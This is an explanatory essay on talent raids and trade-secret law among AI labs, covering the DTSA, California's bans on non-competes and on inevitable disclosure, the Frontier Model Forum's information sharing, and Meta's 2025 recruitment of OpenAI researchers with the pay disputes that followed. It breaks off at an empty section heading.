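# Talent raids and trade-secret lawsuits as sources of hostility between AI labs

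## What can a researcher legally take to a rival AI lab?

An AI lab is a company that trains its own leading AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. They sell competing products and hire researchers from one another, sometimes for very large sums. A talent raid is a deliberate effort by one company to hire several key people from a single rival within a short time. Meta recruited a group of OpenAI's researchers in 2025. That year xAI also sued former engineers, and then OpenAI, over secrets that departing staff had allegedly taken. Apple and OpenAI have since gone to court too.

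Most of these labs have also agreed to warn each other about attacks on their models and dangerous capabilities the models turn out to have. Fights over staff may endanger that cooperation, and how bitter they become depends partly on what a departing researcher may lawfully take. The rules come from the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) and the law of California, where most of the labs have their headquarters or large offices.

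### Why one person's knowledge is worth so much

Labs patent little of what makes a leading model good, because a patent application becomes public and a lab would struggle to detect a rival using its training method inside a closed data centre. They keep their methods secret instead, including which texts go into the training data and in what proportions, which settings keep a long training run from failing, and how to lay out and cool a data centre. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and documents, but much of it is only in the memory of the people who did the work, who take it with them when they leave.

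OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), filed in the xAI case, cites xAI's statement that it had offered two engineers millions of dollars in cash and equity. In the same filing, OpenAI disputes xAI's claim that a former finance executive regarded xAI's data-centre operations as its "secret sauce". OpenAI says the executive was talking about the data-centre team. The difference matters in law because a rival is free to hire a team, even though a design may be a trade secret.

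Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) points out that failed experiments can matter as much as successful ones and are harder to protect, since companies document them less well. According to Courthouse News, in *Waymo v. Uber*, a 2017 lawsuit over self-driving cars, Waymo had spent $50 million finding out what did not work and argued that Uber would gain enormously from knowing where not to invest. An AI lab that has spent weeks of computing time on a method that fails is in much the same position.

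### Trade secrets and general skill

Under the U.S. Code, almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, whether or not anyone has written it down, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A training method that a lab has published meets neither condition, and one that a competent engineer could piece together from public papers does not meet the second.

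California's definition is nearly the same. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company*, Justice Fybel (2002) applied it to a list of things that Schlage, a lock manufacturer, wanted to protect after its vice-president of sales left for its competitor Kwikset. Schlage's manufacturing processes, costs and strategic plans qualified, at least on the evidence so far, because a competitor would want them and Schlage's executives had signed confidentiality agreements. Papers that Schlage had shown to Home Depot did not qualify, because the record contained no secrecy agreement with the retailer. "Information about Schlage's new products" was too vague, because an owner has to describe a secret precisely enough to separate it from what the trade generally knows and from the special knowledge of people skilled in the trade.

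That last requirement protects the researcher. Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting "What Not to Do" as a Negative Trade Secret* explains, citing a 2009 California decision, that the general knowledge, skill and experience someone acquires in a job do not belong to the employer. A person who learned at one lab how to plan a large experiment, or how to find what went wrong in a training run, may do the same at the next lab.

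### The three forms of misappropriation

The DTSA defines misappropriation as wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using someone else's trade secret.

- **Acquisition** means obtaining a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone got it by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, and also breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing another person to break one. Taking a product apart to see how it works is lawful, and so is arriving at the same idea independently.
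- **Disclosure** means revealing the secret without the owner's consent.
- **Use** means putting it to work without that consent. For both disclosure and use, the person must normally have known, or had reason to know, that the secret came through improper means or from someone with a duty to protect it.

A researcher who learned a secret in the ordinary course of a job acquired it honestly, but the duty of secrecy continues after the job ends. Telling a new employer the secret or using it there can still be misappropriation, even if the researcher transferred no files. The new employer is not liable merely because it hired someone who knows a rival's secrets. A federal judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI twice in 2026. The second time, the judge found that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats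 X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

A trade-secret owner that wins can recover its losses and any further gains the other side made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may also award up to twice that amount in extra damages. It may order an owner that sued in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees.

### An engineer who remembers and an engineer who copies

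Suppose an engineer spends a year at one lab on a method for training models on text generated by other models. The method works on small models but fails on large ones. The engineer then takes a job at a rival lab.

The easiest case to judge is an engineer who copies code and test results to a personal laptop on their last evening at work. If the files are trade secrets, copying them in breach of a duty of secrecy can count as improper acquisition, even if the engineer never opens them again. It may also be a crime. The U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* section covers unauthorised copying, downloading and uploading by a person who intends to benefit someone other than the owner and knows that the owner will be harmed.

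An engineer might join a rival lab without taking anything, and in the second week the new team might propose a method that the engineer knows failed at the old lab. Lawyers call the knowledge that a method fails a negative trade secret, and they disagree about how far the law protects it. An influential 1939 summary of American law required that a trade secret be in active use, which ruled out failures. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, the model for most state laws, reversed this. Its drafters, quoted by the American Bar Association, gave the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel considers such knowledge generally protectable in California, but concedes that it is hard to classify as either the company's property or the employee's experience. Pritt, a practising lawyer, thinks it is unclear whether a negative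 trade secret can exist at all.

IPWatchdog's *How to Change Jobs and Embrace Inefficiency* (2018) relays the complaint that it is crazy to make employees feign amnesia and repeat their old mistakes on purpose. William Alsup, the judge in *Waymo v. Uber*, asked whether an engineer needed a "frontal lobotomy" before changing jobs. But Farella Braun + Martel's *Failures Are Valuable IP* observes that if Thomas Edison's assistant had left after 10,000 failed light bulbs, the assistant's next employer could have started at attempt 10,001.

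The engineer in the example could probably safely suggest a cheap trial on a larger model before the team commits, since any careful engineer might suggest that. Reciting the old lab's results would be risky. Saying only "I wouldn't bother with that" falls between the two, and it is hard to predict how a court would treat it.

The two versions also differ in what can be proved, because copying usually leaves traces. Waymo's case centred on evidence that an engineer had downloaded more than 14,000 confidential files just before leaving, according to the court's *Waymo v Uber Order re MSJ on trade secrets*. But Courthouse News noted that Waymo never proved the information had reached Uber. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, expects this problem to be worse with AI. A company can see when a competitor suddenly starts calling its customers, but it can't see from outside whether a competitor's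 model benefited from a stolen training method. It may also have to persuade a judge that its claim is plausible before it gets access to the competitor's records. A lab can therefore suspect a rival for years without finding out whether it is right.

### Why employers in California sue over secrets

In most American states an employer can guard against all this with a non-compete clause, which bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California prohibits such clauses. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract to the extent that it keeps someone out of a lawful profession, trade or business. Crowell & Moring's *California Supreme Court Leaves Intact Broad Prohibitions On Enforceability Of Non-compete Agreements* (2008) reports that the state's Supreme Court, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, rejected employers' argument that narrow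 restrictions should survive, and left exceptions only for such events as the sale or dissolution of a business. The legislature later wrote the ruling into the statute. Since 1 January 2024, under the California Code's *Contracts in Restraint of Trade* (2024), a non-compete clause in an employment contract is void "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies. The amended section also covers contracts to which the restrained person is not a party. On its face that could include a no-poach agreement, in which two employers promise not to recruit each other's staff.

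Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, an employer without a non-compete might still ask a court to stop a former employee from working for a rival, by arguing that the new job would unavoidably draw on the old employer's secrets. In the leading case, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applying Illinois law upheld an order that stopped a PepsiCo manager from taking a senior post at Quaker Oats, a competitor in sports drinks. PepsiCo did not claim that Quaker had stolen anything. The judges thought that the manager would rely on PepsiCo's plans when making decisions for Quaker unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", and they were also troubled by his and Quaker's lack of candour. The doctrine would cover many AI researchers, since someone who trained models at one lab will usually train models at the next.

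California's courts refuse to apply the inevitable disclosure doctrine. Schlage asked for an order under it against its former vice-president, and the court agreed that the facts closely resembled PepsiCo's. The two companies were fierce competitors, and his new job was almost identical to his old one. After a temporary order to return Schlage's material, he had handed in a kitchen garbage bag of shredded documents and 16 destroyed disks, and the court had serious concerns about what he might have taken. Although it acknowledged that most jurisdictions to consider the doctrine had adopted some form of it, the court rejected it because it would in effect give an employer a non-compete that the employer had never negotiated or paid for, and that the employee had no say in.

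Federal law does not offer a way around this. Under the DTSA, a judge may issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something), but it may not prevent a person from taking a job. Any conditions it puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". A judge could perhaps keep a recruit off a particular project for a while. Holland & Knight (2023) surveyed the decisions and found no federal court that had used the DTSA to apply inevitable disclosure where state trade-secret law ruled it out.

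Legal scholars have treated the inevitable disclosure doctrine and non-competes as substitutes. Dogan and Slater (2023) call the doctrine a more insidious threat to job mobility than the non-competes that legislators were restricting. Shoemaker (2025) suggests that many judges reject the doctrine because the employer could have asked for a non-compete, and that they might be more willing to accept it if non-competes were banned. California, by contrast, denies employers both.

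A California lab that loses half a team therefore has few legal options. It can hold the leavers to their confidentiality agreements, and it can sue for misappropriation. Claims of unfair competition or interference often face the objection that California's trade-secret statute displaces them when they rest on the same facts, and OpenAI cited several decisions to that effect in its motion. This makes the trade-secret suit the main option, and it is a hostile one. An employer enforcing a non-compete in another state has to show that the contract is reasonable and that the employee broke it, whereas an employer suing over trade secrets has to accuse a former colleague of something close to theft. If it wants to hold the new employer responsible, it has to accuse the rival as well.

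### Sharing information with a competitor

An information-sharing arrangement is a standing understanding between rival labs to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities, incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main one runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists the three kinds of information it covers: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help in developing biological weapons. A lab that takes part tells competitors about its own weak points, and some of that information might well qualify as trade secrets.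 The agreement requires competitors to use the material only for safety and security, but the lab has little means of checking that they do and must rely on them to comply. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes such sharing as "heavily trust-dependent" and warns that its value erodes quickly once participants fear competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

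## What did Meta offer OpenAI's researchers in 2025, and how did the two companies respond to each other?

Meta began hiring OpenAI's researchers in groups three months after both companies and the other members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement. Senior people at the two companies were soon attacking each other in front of their own staff. Much of what the public knows about the quarrel comes from leaks, especially internal messages that *Wired* obtained and other outlets quoted.

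### How Meta built its new team

Meta went into the summer of 2025 behind its competitors. Its newest family of models, Llama 4, had disappointed people, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading test scores for it. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had also repeatedly delayed the largest Llama 4 model. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Meta had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Offering Up to Nine-Figure Pay for Researchers*, the venture capitalist Deedy Das wrote in early June that Meta was offering more than $2 million a year for AI talent and had still lost several researchers that week to OpenAI and Anthropic.

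Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, led the recruiting himself. Fortune (2025) relayed reports on 12 June that he was courting candidates at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto. He wanted about 50 people for a team working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. He reportedly also sent candidates multi-million-dollar offers over WhatsApp, according to CTech's *Zuckerberg reportedly offers $300 million packages to lure OpenAI staff*.

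To get a leader for the team, Meta bought a stake in Scale AI, which labels and supplies data for training AI models. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June, Jackson (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the investment roughly doubled Scale's valuation, from $14 billion to $29 billion.

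Meta had tried to buy other companies outright, including Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving his post as OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever turned Meta down, and Meta then hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

### The departures of June 2025

On 17 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but that "none of our best people" had accepted (CNN, 2025). OpenAI's executives were still playing down the danger in a public interview shortly before news of the departures broke, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*.

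The first departures to become public were those of three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. *The Wall Street Journal* reported their move to Meta on 25 June, and one of them, Lucas Beyer, confirmed it the next day. Gerut (2025) noted in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* that OpenAI had itself hired all three from Google DeepMind in December 2024. Hiring three colleagues at once from one competitor looks very much like a small talent raid, and OpenAI did so only six months before complaining about Meta's.

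Also on 26 June, TechCrunch reported that Trapit Bansal was leaving for Meta. Bansal had worked at OpenAI since 2022 and had helped create its "o-series" of reasoning models, a kind of model Meta lacked. On 27 June Meta signed Jiahui Yu, who had led OpenAI's perception team, along with Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Fortune, carrying a Bloomberg report, cited unnamed people who knew about the hires. Meta declined to comment. According to The Decoder (2025), an OpenAI engineer wrote on X that the four were a "huge loss" and that OpenAI's leaders should have kept them, then deleted the post.

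On Monday 30 June Zuckerberg told Meta's staff about a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It combined the company's existing AI research and product teams with a new lab to build the next generation of models. Wang became chief AI officer and would run the division with Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Zuckerberg's memo, which Fortune printed in full, named 11 recruits and listed what each had worked on. Seven had come from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a start-up that makes AI voices.

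In his notes on the seven, Zuckerberg credited them with recent OpenAI products. He introduced Zhao as a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and others as co-creators of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI employees who read the notes would have seen their company's work presented as Meta's gain.

The memo does not list the Zurich researchers. Adding them brings the number who left OpenAI for Meta to ten, the same count as in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Press reports from the last days of June give eight because the departures of two of the seven, Huiwen Chang and Ji Lin, were not yet publicly known.

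### What "$100 million" meant

Altman's figure was reported around the world, but people used it for at least three kinds of pay. A signing bonus is money a recruit gets for joining. Yearly pay is everything they receive in a year, including salary, bonuses and any company stock that "vests", or becomes theirs to keep, during that year. A package is the total over several years, and at a large technology company most of it is usually stock that has not yet vested. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part.

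Whether a $100 million offer covers one year or four makes a very large difference. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, earned just under $24 million a year, nearly all of it in stock that vests over four years. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, points out that this comes to almost $100 million over four years. A researcher with a four-year package of $100 million would be paid about as well as Bosworth, which is remarkable but not unheard of. A researcher earning $100 million in one year would make about four times as much as Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer and its best-paid executive in 2024, who received $25.5 million. The median Meta employee received $417,400 that year, according to Gerut.

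Altman said on the podcast that Meta was offering "like $100M signing bonuses, more than that comp [compensation] per year". Siegler finds the yearly figure harder to believe than the bonus, and suspects that Altman either misspoke or combined the bonus with the rest of the package. Paying $100 million up front would also leave a company with little to keep the recruit from leaving soon afterwards. Altman criticised Meta on the podcast for guaranteeing so much money up front, according to *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* (Abdullahi, 2025).

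Bosworth replied on 26 June at an all-staff meeting at Meta, in remarks obtained by The Verge. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, accusing Altman of suggesting that Meta was making such offers to everyone. "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot." In a fuller version that *Wired* published later, he added, "So it's just a lie." But he also said that Meta was filling a small number of leadership roles and that the people in them "do command a premium". He said the $100 million was "all these different things", not a sign-on bonus.

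Bosworth denied that Meta had made such offers to everyone, but Altman had only said that they went to "a lot of people on our team". Bosworth also explained that the $100 million was made up of several kinds of pay, which came close to confirming that a few people had received offers of about that size. He had reason to make the offers sound rare, because his audience was full of engineers who earned a small fraction of such sums, and some of them were bound to wonder why.

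Altman had reasons to make the offers sound generous. When someone on X suggested that he had mentioned the number to make people with real offers from Meta feel underpaid, Beyer answered, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that." Beyer, who had just left OpenAI, was joking, and his reply doesn't prove what Altman intended. But Siegler thought the tactic plausible, because a very large number could also set Meta's existing employees against the new ones.

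Beyer's denial was narrower than many headlines implied. He called it "fake news" that he and his two colleagues had received $100 million signing bonuses. His denial is strong evidence about those three people, since he had seen his own contract, but it doesn't show what Meta offered more senior people or how much the Zurich researchers' packages were worth in total.

### What reporters found

Several newspapers and magazines investigated the offers independently. Their figures, most of which Siegler collected, refer to a different kind of pay than Altman's figures do.

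| Amount | What it covered | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Signing bonus | Altman, on the record, 17 June |
| More than $100 million | Pay per year | Altman, on the record, 17 June |
| Seven to nine figures | Whole package | *The New York Times*, 10 June, from unnamed people |
| $100 million | Whole package, for some people | *The Wall Street Journal*, 22 June, stated as fact |
| As high as $100 million | At least one formal offer | *The New York Times*, late June, from two unnamed people |
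| Eight figures in cash, plus eight figures in stock each year | Signing bonus and yearly stock | The Information, late June, without naming anyone |
| Up to $300 million | Four-year package, with over $100 million in the first year | *Wired*, early July, from unnamed people |

Altman is the only named source for a specific figure, and he was competing with Meta for the same people. The unnamed sources are more credible because *The New York Times* reported nine-figure packages a week before he spoke on the podcast, so its report can't have been based on what he said there.

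The Information's account helps explain how the confusion might have arisen. Eight figures means from $10 million to just under $100 million. Even at the bottom of both ranges, a cash bonus and four years of stock would total $50 million, and an offer in the middle would easily exceed $100 million. A researcher describing such an offer to a colleague might mention both the signing bonus and the total, and people could have confused the two as the story spread.

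The highest figure came from *Wired*, whose sources said Meta had made at least ten offers to OpenAI staff of up to $300 million over four years, with the first year's stock vesting immediately. Siegler, in *Meta's 'Godfather' Offer*, concedes that this is not a signing bonus in the usual sense. But stock that a recruit could sell almost immediately comes close to one, and he concluded that Altman had been nearer the truth than Bosworth.

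Meta rejected the report. Its spokesman Andy Stone called such claims false and said people had "misrepresented" the company's pay packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Meta did not publish the real terms.

In the same *Wired* report, a source who knew the contracts said that none of the OpenAI researchers who joined Meta had received the $300 million offer, so the people who did receive it had apparently stayed. The pay of the ten who moved is unknown. Bloomberg described Meta's usual arrangement as a signing bonus, a salary and stock. Much of the stock depended on performance, and it sometimes took more than four years to vest.

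Bloomberg also reported that Meta had agreed to pay the former head of Apple's team for large AI models about $200 million over several years. If that is right, Meta made at least one deal on this scale, though not with someone from OpenAI.

The evidence supports the claim that Meta offered a small number of people packages worth $100 million or more. *Wired*'s sources also lend some support to Altman's claim about yearly pay, at least for the first year of the largest offers. There is little evidence beyond his own word for a cash signing bonus of $100 million. *The New York Times* once mentioned signing bonuses above $100 million, but its more detailed reporting described whole offers, and Siegler suspected that the mention came from Altman's remarks.

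The number of offers is also uncertain. One article in *The New York Times* reported that Meta made offers to more than 45 OpenAI researchers. Another reported that Meta contacted more than 45 and made formal offers to only some of them. The second account is more careful and probably more accurate.

### OpenAI's two memos

OpenAI first responded to the departures on Saturday 28 June, the day after Meta signed the group of four. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff on Slack that he had a visceral feeling "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He asked them to trust that leadership had not been "sitting idly by", according to Entrepreneur's *‘I’ll Fight to Keep Every One of You’*.

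Chen said that he, Altman and others were working "around the clock to talk to those with offers", and that OpenAI was "recalibrating comp", or reviewing what it paid. He promised to fight to keep people, though The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* notes that he also set limits on how far he would go.

Chen's comparison to a break-in became the most quoted line of the affair, and it changed slightly as outlets repeated it. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, wrote that Chen had called the loss of talent "theft". In the wording that other outlets quote, he was describing how the loss felt. Someone who reads only Goldman's version could easily think that OpenAI had accused Meta of a crime.

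After Zuckerberg announced the new team, Altman wrote to staff in a cooler and more contemptuous tone than Chen's. *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he described Meta as "acting in a way that feels somewhat distasteful". He granted that Meta had hired "a few great people", but said it had failed to get the ones it most wanted and "had to go quite far down their list". He added that he had lost track of how many OpenAI employees Meta had tried to make its chief scientist.

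He wrote that the industry was on the whole devoted to its mission, though "there will always be some mercenaries", and predicted that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". He contrasted OpenAI, whose main aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) in a good way, with companies that wanted it for some other purpose. He added that OpenAI would still be at work long after Meta had moved on to its "next flavor of the week". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* quotes this part of the message at length.

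Altman's word "mercenaries" was harsher than it may look, because it referred to people who had been colleagues until that week and whom many of his readers still knew as friends. He did not name anyone, but a researcher who had gone to Meta for more computing power or a better job would almost certainly have understood the implication that they had left for money.

Altman also told staff in his message that OpenAI was assessing pay for its entire research organisation, and that he wanted to do it "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target". He said OpenAI's stock had far more room to rise than Meta's. Critics saw a contradiction. Jackson wrote in a subheading, "When Meta dangles cash, it's mercenary; when OpenAI does, it's mission." Gizmodo called the pay review a stunning admission and argued that Altman was being forced to play Meta's game.

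The criticism is fair, because Altman appealed to the motive he had just called mercenary when he told employees that their stock would make them richer than a rival's would. But it doesn't refute everything he wrote. A company can believe that its mission attracts people and also accept that it must pay them close to the market rate. Raising pay for everyone also treats staff differently from matching offers for the few whom a competitor happened to call.

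OpenAI gave its whole staff a week off to "recharge". Gizmodo took this as a sign of alarm and described it as a way to keep employees from recruiters. That is a guess about motive, and recruiters could still call employees at home.

### Did Meta have to go far down its list?

Altman's boast was partly true. *Wired*'s sources confirmed that Meta had offered a senior OpenAI researcher the job of chief scientist, which the researcher declined, and Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June named nobody for the role. In December, Chen said that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that they had all refused (Roytburg, 2025, *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’*). Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, but his account fits the report that the people who received the largest offers stayed.

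The suggestion that Meta had to settle for lesser people is harder to accept. Their former colleague's deleted post counts against it, as does Zuckerberg's description of several of the seven as having helped build OpenAI's most successful models. On 30 July, about a month after Altman's memo, Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that Zhao, who had come from OpenAI, was now chief scientist of the new effort. Altman had said that OpenAI's people kept turning that job down.

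Bosworth, by contrast, told Meta's staff that Altman was exaggerating "because we are succeeding at getting talent from OpenAI", and that Altman was not very happy about it. He also said that OpenAI was making counter-offers, so by his account both companies were driving up the price of talent.

### Meta's defence of its spending

Zuckerberg gave his own account in a July interview with The Information, which Siegler discusses at length in *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*. He said the reported figures "aren't accurate by themselves" but agreed that it was "a very hot market". He said every lab wanted the same few excellent researchers, and he thought a leading model needed only a small team, ideally one whose members could each keep the whole project in mind.

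He justified the cost by arguing that a company planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres should do whatever it takes to hire the 50 or 70 best people to use them. If all ten of the reported $300 million offers had been accepted, Meta would have owed $3 billion over four years, or $750 million a year. That would have added only roughly 1% to the $64 billion to $72 billion Meta planned to spend on data centres in 2025. The same sum would have been a much greater burden for OpenAI, which had no advertising business to fund it.

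Zuckerberg also denied that money was the main attraction. He said recruits used to ask how large their team would be, but now wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most processors. He added that Meta would have "by far the most compute per researcher" and that people enjoyed starting from scratch. He repeated the argument to investors on 30 July, saying recruits were excited because Meta had everything needed to build leading models and deliver them to billions of people.

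A recruiter has reason to say this, and Meta wouldn't have needed to offer enormous pay packages if computing power had been enough by itself. But some researchers seem to have weighed the work against the money. OpenAI employees who spoke to *Wired* anonymously said they were comparing the pay with the influence they could have at each company, and several thought they would have more influence at OpenAI. One said that $300 million was "about how much it would take for me to go work at Meta".

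### Who took offence, and at what

Chen wrote about the loss of researchers as if his home were no longer safe. Altman criticized Meta's conduct and motives, and predicted that its approach would cause "very deep cultural problems". At Meta, Bosworth was angry at Altman for talking publicly about the offers and, in Bosworth's view, misdescribing them.

In the remarks that became public, none of them accused anyone of breaking the law. Chen and Altman did not claim that the researchers had copied files or that Meta had asked for OpenAI's secrets, and neither mentioned a promise by Meta not to recruit OpenAI's staff. Under California law, the researchers were free to leave and Meta was free to hire them.

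OpenAI also could not object on principle to hiring from competitors. It had taken the Zurich researchers from Google DeepMind, and by the second week of July it had just hired several engineers from Meta and xAI, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He’s ‘Politically Homeless’ After Leaving the Democratic Party*. Meta's campaign was different because it was faster and more expensive, and because the chief executive ran it in person. OpenAI could reasonably complain about the speed, since eight people who leave within days of each other may do much more damage to a research group than the same eight leaving over two years, when others have time to take over their work. But the hiring was lawful, so OpenAI could not have taken that complaint to court.

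Not every founder who lost a senior colleague to Zuckerberg described it as a burglary. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Gross, to Meta that same week, after refusing to be bought. Sutskever thanked Gross for his early contributions, wished him well and wrote that the company was "flattered" by the interest of would-be buyers. Safe Superintelligence's circumstances were easier than OpenAI's, since Sutskever said that Gross's time there had already been "winding down" and the technical team was staying.

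The anger cooled quickly, at least in public. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Altman Looks to Zuckerberg Reunion Amid Poaching Spat* (2025) reports that on 8 July, at a conference for technology and media executives in Sun Valley, Idaho, Altman told reporters that he had not spoken to Zuckerberg since the departures but expected to see him there and was "looking forward to it". He also said he felt "fine" about the contest for talent. An executive would probably say that to reporters whatever he felt, so this is weak evidence of a reconciliation.

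Chen's change of tone is more convincing, because he had been the angriest. In the podcast interview that Roytburg reported in December, he recalled that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire from OpenAI. This had shocked Chen at the time, but he now laughed as he told the story, and said he had started taking soup from a Korean restaurant to people he hoped to hire from Meta.

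## Does pay or mission decide where AI researchers work?

Altman's prediction that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" is based on a claim about why researchers choose one lab over another. Job changes over the more than a year since then provide a rough test of that claim.

If mission decides where researchers work, people who believe in their lab should turn down much larger offers, and those who left for money should leave again when someone offers more. People should also quit a lab whose purpose has changed, however well it pays. If pay decides, researchers should go where they expect to earn the most and stay while they have valuable unvested stock. They should return to a former employer only if it offers more than the new one.

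Pay and mission explanations often predict the same behaviour. An OpenAI employee who turned Meta down in July 2025 may have cared about OpenAI's aims or expected its stock to do better than Meta's offer. The stock would have been a good bet, since investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion that spring and at $500 billion in a share sale in October. The most informative cases, in which someone clearly gave up money, are rare.

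### What the retention figures measure

The most quoted numbers come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through a database of more than 650 million people. SignalFire (2025) reported in May that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, against 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for moves between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

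These figures could reflect either mission or pay. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-minded company. SignalFire credited Anthropic's culture and the freedom it gives researchers, but also called it "the hot new startup", and stock in such a company can make people rich.

The ratios also depend on the labs' sizes. If one lab has three times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, three will move to the smaller lab for every one who moves to the larger. OpenAI and DeepMind both had more staff than Anthropic, which explains some of the imbalance, though probably not all of it.

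Meta's 64% retention rate is almost no help in judging how many of its AI researchers stayed. SignalFire relied on LinkedIn profiles, and LinkedIn does not list Meta's AI staff separately. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the people counted had joined between 2021 and early 2023. Meta laid off about 21,000 employees in late 2022 and 2023, and the 64% does not separate people who quit from people who lost their jobs. SignalFire also published all four percentages before Meta's recruiting campaign began, so they cannot show how staff responded to its offers.

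The June 2026 edition, SignalFire (2026), reports that human resources and recruiting make up 9.2% of the staff at six leading labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies. It has no retention figures for individual labs.

The best figures for 2026 come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information and left out managers and executives. The table lists Zeki's results alongside SignalFire's, including the August 2025 ratios that OODA Loop relayed.

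| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) | Engineers hired for each one who left (SignalFire, August 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left (Zeki, 2025 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 (whole company) | 3 |

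The two estimates for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs over periods that only partly overlap, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. Public profiles probably contribute to it, because people update them late, leave out short jobs, or wait to name a new employer until it suits them. Someone who spends three weeks at a rival and then returns may never appear to have left.

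A high ratio of hires to departures can also simply reflect fast growth. Zeki's other figures allow a rough correction, since they show Anthropic's research and engineering staff growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. If each company started the year with 100 such staff, Anthropic would lose about 7 at its ratio of 22 hires per departure, and OpenAI would lose about 21 at its own ratio. The calculation mixes growth rates averaged over several years with ratios from one, but it suggests that Anthropic does lose fewer people. However, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that the start-ups' short histories make their retention hard to judge, and SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) leaves new AI labs out of its long-term comparisons for the same reason.

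Zeki also recorded where people went after leaving DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta, whose approach Altman had called distasteful, attracted more of them than OpenAI did.

These averages describe thousands of people, but the fights between labs concern very few. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) estimates that perhaps a few hundred people can build leading AI systems at scale. Their individual careers are better evidence than the averages of whether pay or mission decides where they work.

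### What became of Meta's recruits

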